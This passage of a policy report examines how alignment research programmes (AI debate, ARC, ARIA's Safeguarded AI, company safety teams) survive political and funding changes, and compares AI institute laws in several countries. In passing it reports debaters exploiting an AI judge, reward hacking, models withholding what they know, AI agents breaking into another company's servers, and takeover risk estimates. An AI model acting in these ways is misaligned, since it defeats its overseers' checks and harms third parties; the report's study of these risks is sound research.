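*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems. Suppose an AI system called Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, which counts as true if most of them do. A second system, Bob, looks for mistakes. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single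 error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he can show that her case is that fragile.

The protocol saves more judgements when the debaters have to break each claim down further. With three levels, Bob has about a 1 in 64 chance (¼ × ¼ × ¼) of reaching a false claim that a person can judge directly. A few hundred repetitions would therefore almost certainly expose the lie, whereas checking everything would take almost a million judgements (99³). Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better unless it assumes something about how people reach their judgements, so researchers who take up the problem later will know that a large improvement requires such an assumption.

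Researchers have not settled the foundations, though. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), published a month later, argues that any study of the subject should centre on learning, because a developer has to train a model to give the right answers, as well as check its answers.

Experiments with debate have given mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In some, the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The same paper credits *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to please its grader instead of doing the task. In that study, one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, the first replied, and an AI judge decided. The result came eight years after debate was first proposed.

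This work continued for eight years without depending on any single organisation. OpenAI produced the 2018 and 2020 work. Google DeepMind produced the 2024 protocol and worked with AISI on the next one, and researchers at two American universities wrote the latest with a colleague at Google DeepMind. Individuals provided more of the continuity. Irving has worked on debate for three employers, and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind co-wrote all three protocols from 2024 onwards.

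### The Alignment Research Center since 2021

Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the approach ARC's theoretical programme takes.

ARC began by looking for a way to get at information that a model has but does not show in its output, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts security-camera footage. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a normal picture even though it has, in some sense, worked out that the picture is false. The account describes the idea as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments.

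The researchers later tried to estimate the chance of very rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of catching it. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, methods that looked inside a model beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks and a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that if running a network on random cases can estimate a quantity, analysing the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

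*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of ARC's researchers, describes the main result so far as an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm averages over all possible settings of the network, whereas a safety method would have to work on the particular settings that training produces. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure it hopes to find in trained networks. Work on detecting when a model gives good answers for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold. ARC has also barely started working out what an AI system should be aligned to, and will not be able to test its ideas about that for years.

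ARC's programme continued after its founder, Christiano, left to join the US institute in April 2024. ARC's researchers developed the matching sampling principle while he was away, and he came back as executive director in 2026. When he returned, the US institute lost the person best placed to start an alignment programme there.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that the researchers will know within 6 to 12 months. That is much sooner than one might expect from ARC's five-year history, and it is possible only because ARC now has a specific conjecture to test.

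### Safeguarded AI since 2024

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It is closely related to alignment research. Its researchers look for mathematical proof that what a model produces, such as a program or a control system for a power grid, is safe to use, whereas alignment research tries to make the model itself trustworthy.

The original plan had three parts: tools for writing and checking the proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and demonstrations in industry. The second part lasted less than two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to use the tools without special training. With applications about to close, he told colleagues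 he would probably not choose any of the applicants. One of them asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this part, almost a third of the budget, to the tools. It later cancelled a second round of industrial demonstrations and turned towards cyber security. In the spring of 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a political reason for the change as well as a technical one. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that developers should release powerful AI only with mathematical checks in place, and such an agreement had become less likely.

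Researchers who already had funding fared better than applicants. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, contracts for the tools continued unchanged and the first industrial projects will run to their scheduled end. The team on one of these projects, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work. The main aim is a free toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write software with proofs of correctness, and it is still being built.

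ARIA's parent department changed and Britain had three prime ministers in this period, but ministers did not cause any of these changes to Safeguarded AI. The law that protects ARIA from ministers does not protect a programme from ARIA's own managers, and was never meant to. ARIA regards this as a strength. Its paper *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and questions the assumption "that continuity is what produces progress". Safeguarded AI partly supports that view, since continuing with the 2024 plan would have wasted money. But although ARIA changed much of the plan, it kept a good deal of continuity in the programme's people and central aim. The new director already knew the programme and its researchers, and the work on tools never stopped.

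### Companies and charities

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company set a four-year target and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after creating it. The Next Web quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

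OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned, and the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. OpenAI disputes a report that it also broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company had strong research leaders in each area, all reporting to its head of safety. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether a team still exists when its members work in several places than about who does the work.

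In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said on 1 October that an investigation had found they handled confidential material outside its procedures. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes an open letter in which the researchers gave their side. Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out",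 but did not give details.

Both accounts may be partly true, because a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule in a way that obstructs safety work. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, some of the work will be hard to hand over, because Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and a successor would have to rebuild those relationships.

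Charities can fail just as suddenly. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and within months had promised well over $100 million, part of it for AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised, and recipients risked having to return money they had already spent. ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers. ARC could keep going because it had other donors.

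| Team, programme or fund | Type of organisation | Time it has lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's theoretical research | Charity | 5 years so far | Changed its main question; founder left and returned |
| Safeguarded AI | Government agency | 2½ years of a planned 3½ | Dropped one part, changed its applications and director |
| AISI's alignment team | Government | 19 months since its first agenda | Continued after its department closed |
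| Mission Alignment | Company | 16 months | OpenAI disbanded it |
| Superalignment | Company | 10 months of a planned 4 years | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
| FTX Future Fund | Charity | 9 months | Its donor went bankrupt |

On this evidence, government is no less stable than the alternatives. AISI's alignment team has already outlasted two of OpenAI's. But the list is too short to give failure rates and includes some of the best-known private failures. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has supported work on debate for several years.

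The larger difference is what causes the interruptions. A company may end a programme because its leaders quarrel or a product needs the computing power, and it need not explain the decision to anyone. A charity may depend on one person's fortune. Governments usually leave more of a public record, and some of their interruptions fall on known dates, although the removal of Burns after a few days shows that they can also act without warning. While a programme is running, government also struggles to match what a company offers, such as higher pay and daily access to unreleased models.

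These risks differ, so a line of research with teams in all three sectors is safer than one with three teams in government. A fall in the value of AI companies could still hurt both their own research teams and donors who hold their shares, though a British election would probably affect neither.

### The argument from short timelines

Some people think political continuity will soon stop mattering for alignment research. If AI systems overtake human researchers within three years, a seven-year programme cannot finish in time, and a law protecting it for ten years is pointless.

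The best recent evidence for this view comes from METR. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

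Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes in four steps:

- AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
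- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten.
- If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%.

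These warnings are reason enough to doubt any plan that delivers nothing until 2033, but they do not fix a date. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's figure of ten also depends on her simple model of how labour and computing power combine. Christiano placed much of the three-year risk later than the next 6 to 12 months. He also wants companies to pause work on better algorithms, which would give alignment researchers more time.

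Even three years is too long to avoid politics. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, and a new US presidential term begins in January 2029, both within three years of Christiano's lecture. A three-month delay would also take up 8% of a three-year window, and a larger share of a shorter one.

Suppose a programme needs three years, and there is a 50% chance that its result will come too late to be useful. If it also has a 10% risk of being ended each year, it has a 73% chance of finishing and a 36% chance of finishing in time. Removing the risk of interruption would raise the latter to 50%, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the result were certain to come in time, the gain would be 27 points. On these assumptions, half the benefit of continuity remains even when timelines are short.

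Christiano expects very powerful AI soon but still decided to lead a theoretical project. In *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If they do, he expects people to have months or years, not decades, to find a different approach. They would also be dealing with emergencies, and might not understand solutions from AI systems quickly enough to trust them. So he would prefer to do as much of the thinking as possible in advance. As evidence that early thinking can last, he points to an essay on alignment he wrote in 2016, which he considers a good description of the AI of 2026.

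He is recruiting for ARC, so he has an interest in the argument. His argument is also a stronger case for starting theoretical work now than for guaranteeing it for ten years. ARC expects AI to do more and more of its research and is hiring someone to speed this up. If that succeeds, a question that once took five years might take one.

Theory may still take longer than its supporters hope. Five years passed between the description of obfuscated arguments and a protocol that avoids them for a broad class of problems, and it is still unknown whether real questions belong to that class. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so AI could speed up the proofs in alignment research while helping much less with judging whether a theorem is useful for understanding a real model.

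### What survives when a programme stops

Published proofs can outlast the government funding that produced them. Ammann's plan for Safeguarded AI builds on seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved it correct in 2009. DARPA later used it in a programme under Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. In 2014 the Australian government decided to stop funding NICTA, which merged into the national science agency, and in 2021 that agency dropped the seL4 group. By then the code and proofs were public and an independent foundation was looking after them. The group moved to a university in Sydney.

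Code and datasets are less durable. Someone has to keep code working as other software changes, and Ammann lists maintaining Safeguarded AI's toolkit after 2027 among the programme's unsolved problems. A dataset of human judgements about debates remains available indefinitely, but if the debaters were models from 2024, it may have little bearing on models from 2027.

Researchers usually lose access to models when they leave the organisation that arranged it, and published results cannot always replace that access. For example, METR's staff saw evidence at Anthropic that they could not publish, so new staff would inherit their conclusions without being able to check most of the reasons for them.

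Teams can sometimes move to another organisation. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar work there. OpenAI had also published the Superalignment team's main study, with its code, five months before dissolving the team. But the members did not all go to the same place, and the computing power stayed with OpenAI.

Unpublished judgement is the hardest part of a research programme to replace, and even a small programme like ARC can depend on a lot of it. The researcher who described ARC's agenda concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", a central term in its work, and that readers will get only a partial sense of what it means. Some of ARC's problems are ready to hand to academics, who could extend its method to other kinds of network. If ARC closed, outsiders could continue that work but would struggle with its work on real-world data,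 which still requires too much background to hand over.

Researchers can write some of this judgement down. In 2025 David Matolcsi published an account of the obstacles facing ARC's agenda, which is the kind of record a successor would need. But it soon became dated, because it came out before much of what ARC now considers central.

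## Laws and budgets designed to make AI institutes last

When a programme stops, the main loss is its staff's knowledge, so a law or budget meant to protect it has to keep the team employed and working on the same problem. Canada, South Korea and Japan already have arrangements that might do this for their AI institutes, while Britain and the United States have mostly just proposed them.

### Canada, South Korea and Japan

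In its April 2024 budget, Canada's Liberal government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which it opened that November. The institute pays two older organisations to run most of its research. The National Research Council, a government research body founded in 1916, works on problems the government chooses. CIFAR, a research charity, holds competitions for university researchers.

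Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and won an election the next month. A general AI bill had died in January when Trudeau suspended Parliament, but the institute did not depend on it. CIFAR awarded its first safety grants later in 2025. They were worth only around C$100,000 each, so the five-year budget had not yet led to research projects of that length. The budget is also less secure than its five-year term suggests, because Parliament approves spending each year. In July 2025, Carney's finance minister asked most departments to plan savings that would reach 15% within three years.

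South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a national laboratory. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed a general AI law on 26 December, with almost no votes against. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the presidency in June 2025. The institute continued its work on testing and safety policy under him.

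The Korean law, in effect since January 2026, permits the science minister to run an AI safety institute, whose tasks include research on risks and safety technology, and permits the government to fund it. The law requires neither, so a minister who lost interest could stop supporting the institute. The institute's staff work for an established government laboratory, but its funding can also be cut. Yoon's government cut national research spending by about 15% in 2024, including money for government laboratories, before raising it again.

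Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body, in February 2024. Japan has since had two new prime ministers, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi, both from the same party as their predecessor. The institute has mainly written guides to testing AI systems and coordinated the work of ministries. Takaichi said in December 2025 that the institute should double its staff and eventually match the size of Britain's. Japan's 2025 AI law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but did not give the institute its own legal basis.

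All three institutes outlasted a change of leader, but none has faced a government that wanted less of its work. The governing party changed only in South Korea, and the incoming party had voted for the AI law. The institutes' record is also better evidence about whether organisations last than about whether long research programmes do, because the Japanese and Korean institutes concentrate on testing and guidance, and most of Canada's grants are too new to have needed renewal.

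### Britain's promised law

Labour's first legislative programme, in July 2024, mentioned rules for the most powerful AI models but did not include a bill. That November, Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within a year. The law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and AISI would become an arm's-length body with the independence to act in the public interest.

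Ministers did neither. In early 2025 they postponed the bill, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the new US administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay. Meanwhile, the government had turned against arm's-length bodies in general, which would have made it awkward to create a new one. Starmer announced in March 2025 that he would abolish NHS England, the largest of them, and in April ministers began reviewing all the others with a view to closing or merging many.

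In July 2026 Burnham instead moved AISI into an office that works directly for him. Arm's-length status would not necessarily have prevented a move, since ARIA has its own statute and still changed departments that month. But that status could have given AISI its own board, accounts and contracts, so that through a move researchers kept the same employer and the same people could approve their spending. It would also have let the institute publish a warning like the one in its November letter without waiting for a prime minister to ask.

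The other half of Kyle's promise, a legal duty on companies to provide their models, might have mattered more. It would protect AISI's testing if a company changed its mind about giving access, and the institute's standing with ministers depends on that testing. But a new majority in Parliament could repeal either provision.

### The American bills

The bill that has gone furthest in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would write the US institute into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a larger institute with some of the duties of a regulator.

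| Provision | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The commerce secretary appoints one within three months | The same |
| Dismissal | No fixed term and no limit on dismissal | The same |
| Research | Measures what AI systems can do over time; supports standards in areas such as interpretability | Studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI; robustness and interpretability are among its purposes |
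| Publication | Must publish standards and guidelines; may publish test results | Must publish summaries of auditors' findings; no duty to publish its own test results |
| Money | Permits $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Permits $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large AI companies |
| Expiry | Five years after it becomes law | Three years after it becomes law |

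Neither text requires alignment research, but both allow it. The draft comes closer to requiring it, because its definition of interpretability includes finding the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior". The House bill has a general clause that lets the director take any other action needed to keep the United States ahead in AI research and evaluation. Under either text, the director could choose whether to set up an alignment team.

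Some clauses respond to officials' sidelining of the institute in 2026. Both texts would include the director in any AI policy process that the president's office convenes, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The House bill would also require a yearly report to two congressional committees on the institute's budget, priorities and staff shortages, so Congress would learn about some problems even if the institute published no test results.

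The expiry dates are less helpful. A permanent law is usually hard to repeal, but opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, it would lapse in early 2030, about a year into the next presidential term. The House bill has a smaller problem. If it became law in January 2027, it would expire in January 2032, so the money it permits for the 2032 financial year would be available for less than four months. The institute could continue by executive decision after either law lapsed, as it does now, but without the law's protection.

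The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). The bill then stalled, and in mid-September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

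The Great American AI Act never became a formal bill. It lost most Democrats' support because it proposed overriding many state AI laws, according to Transformer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces. In July they introduced its section on audits and transparency as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte's formal support.

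*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised version has no Republican co-sponsor |
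| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast a model's capabilities may grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

These powers could protect the institute better than a clause about its director would. If companies needed its approval to release a model, they would want it to stay open, because closing it would leave them with no legal way to release one. But regulatory work could crowd out research, because companies will complain when approvals are delayed and nobody outside the institute will do the same for research.

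Timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The bill's sponsors were still inviting comments on the text when they published an outline in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office.

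Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of all three proposals there, though Trump could still veto them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has her own AI safety framework, which would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Divided government may help the institute even if no bill passes, as it seems to have helped the agencies Lewis studied.

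### Why authorised money may never arrive

Almost everyone who discussed the institute's budget in the summer of 2026 wanted to raise it. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman supported an increase. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee in July that the institute could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

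Obernolte withdrew the amendment anyway, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer reports that a House rule also stood in the way, because it stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the institute was $20 million, so the bill would permit $7 million a year less than the administration had requested for 2027. At IFP's estimate of staff costs, $20 million would pay for 57 specialists, leaving nothing for computing.

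Obernolte's bill would authorise $120 million for the institute over six years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It gave the institute $10 million in each of the financial years 2024, 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the institute would receive $60 million over six years, half the authorised amount. Such gaps are common. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

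Different committees write authorisations and appropriations, and the appropriators have to fit every agency into a fixed total. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides $77.3 billion for the group of agencies that includes the institute's parent, $670 million less than in 2026. Any increase for the institute would have to come from another programme that has its own defenders.

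Funding can also arrive late. The 2026 financial year began with a 43-day shutdown, followed by a stopgap that held spending at 2025 levels until 30 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House, Senate Appropriators Would Provide NTIA $50 Million for FY2026*. Establishing the institute in law would not have prevented either.

A president can still try to withhold money after Congress has appropriated it. A 1974 law lets the president delay spending, or freeze it for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel it. In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, fewer than 45 days before the money would expire at the end of the financial year. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it. Seven senators had proposed suspending these powers for 2026, in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record.

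The Great American AI Act draft deals with some of these problems. Its appropriations would remain available until spent, so a president could not wait for them to expire. Unspent money could also pay staff during a shutdown, and the institute could spend the fees it collects without a new vote in Congress. But the draft makes the fees optional, and a director whom the commerce secretary can dismiss might choose not to charge them.

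### Five devices compared

The proposals combine several devices, which protect against different things.

| Device | An interruption it would stop | One it would not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codification | A president or minister closing the institute by announcement | A budget of almost nothing | Only a new law can update its duties |
| Fixed term for the director | Routine replacement by a new minister | A resignation | A poor director is harder to remove |
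| Multi-year money | A gap between yearly budgets | A director moving researchers to urgent tests | Legislators lose their yearly say |
| Duty to publish | An open-ended ban on reports | Fewer tests, or vaguer reports | Companies may share less |
| Grants already committed | A funding delay during a reorganisation | Cancellation of the next competition | The government cannot easily redirect the money |

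Codification protects mainly against abolition, which nobody attempted in the United States in 2025 and 2026, but the events of those years give a rough test of its other effects. If Obernolte's bill had been law throughout, it would have prevented the official renamings and limited changes to the institute's duties. Its clause on policy meetings might also have given the institute more say when the government restricted Anthropic's models. But the secretary could still have removed Burns after four days, and officials could still have stopped the test reports, because the bill leaves publication to a director they can dismiss. The plan to move three senior staff to the White House would also have been legal.

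A fixed term would have addressed the removal of Burns more directly, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision makes it doubtful that one would bind a president. Even a director with a legal right to stay may leave. Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned as director of the National Science Foundation in April 2025, with 16 months left in his six-year statutory term, as the administration was cancelling grants and planning deep cuts. British ministers could more reliably be held to a contract, but AISI's directors have not left in public disputes with them. A deadline for replacing a director might be more useful than a fixed term. Both American texts set a deadline only for the first appointment, and by early November 2026 the US institute had gone more than three months without a permanent head.

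Multi-year funding protects an institute from late budgets, which are far more common than governments abolishing research bodies. How well it does so depends on who can reopen the settlement. British governments have already reopened the 2025 research settlement, whereas an American appropriation that never expires can be cut only by another act of Congress, although the president may try to delay it. Fees are steadier but come with obligations. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies since 1992 and in return agrees to targets for how quickly it reviews their products. An AI institute that relied on fees would probably face similar pressure to put testing ahead of research.

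A legal duty to publish would be the most direct answer to the June 2026 pause, but no proposal contains one that covers the institute's own tests. Experience with climate reports suggests that such a duty would help, though slowly. A 1990 law requires the US government to publish an assessment of climate change at least every four years. When the George W. Bush administration missed the 2004 deadline, environmental groups sued, and a judge ordered it to publish by May 2008. Outsiders can enforce such a duty in court, but a court cannot replace the experts who write the report, and in April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed everyone writing the next assessment.

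The duty to publish could also reduce what the institute learns. Companies provide their models voluntarily, and under both American texts, the institute will not publish information they supply without their consent. A company that expected an embarrassing report might stop cooperating. Legislators could limit this risk by allowing the institute to withhold dangerous details and delay a report for a fixed period. A duty to publish only alignment research would be less likely to discourage cooperation, since much of that research concerns general methods and not the weaknesses of one company's model. It would also let others continue the research if the team broke up.

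Committed grants have the best record in Britain, where the Alignment Project's first round continued through the abolition of the science department. They are weaker in the United States, where federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities if the award's termination clause allows it. In August 2025, Trump ordered agencies to make termination easier. Two Colorado senators later proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, that would bar agencies from ending awards already made.

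A government can go further and pay the whole sum to an independent foundation at the start. Canada did this in 1997 with the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which began with C$800 million and still funds research equipment. But in 2002 Canada's auditor general criticised the use of such foundations in a chapter called "Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach", because Parliament had too little information about them and ministers had few ways to act if something went wrong. That loss of control is small for a three-year alignment grant of a few hundred thousand pounds, but it would be much harder to defend for a ten-year endowment, since the field may look very different in three years.
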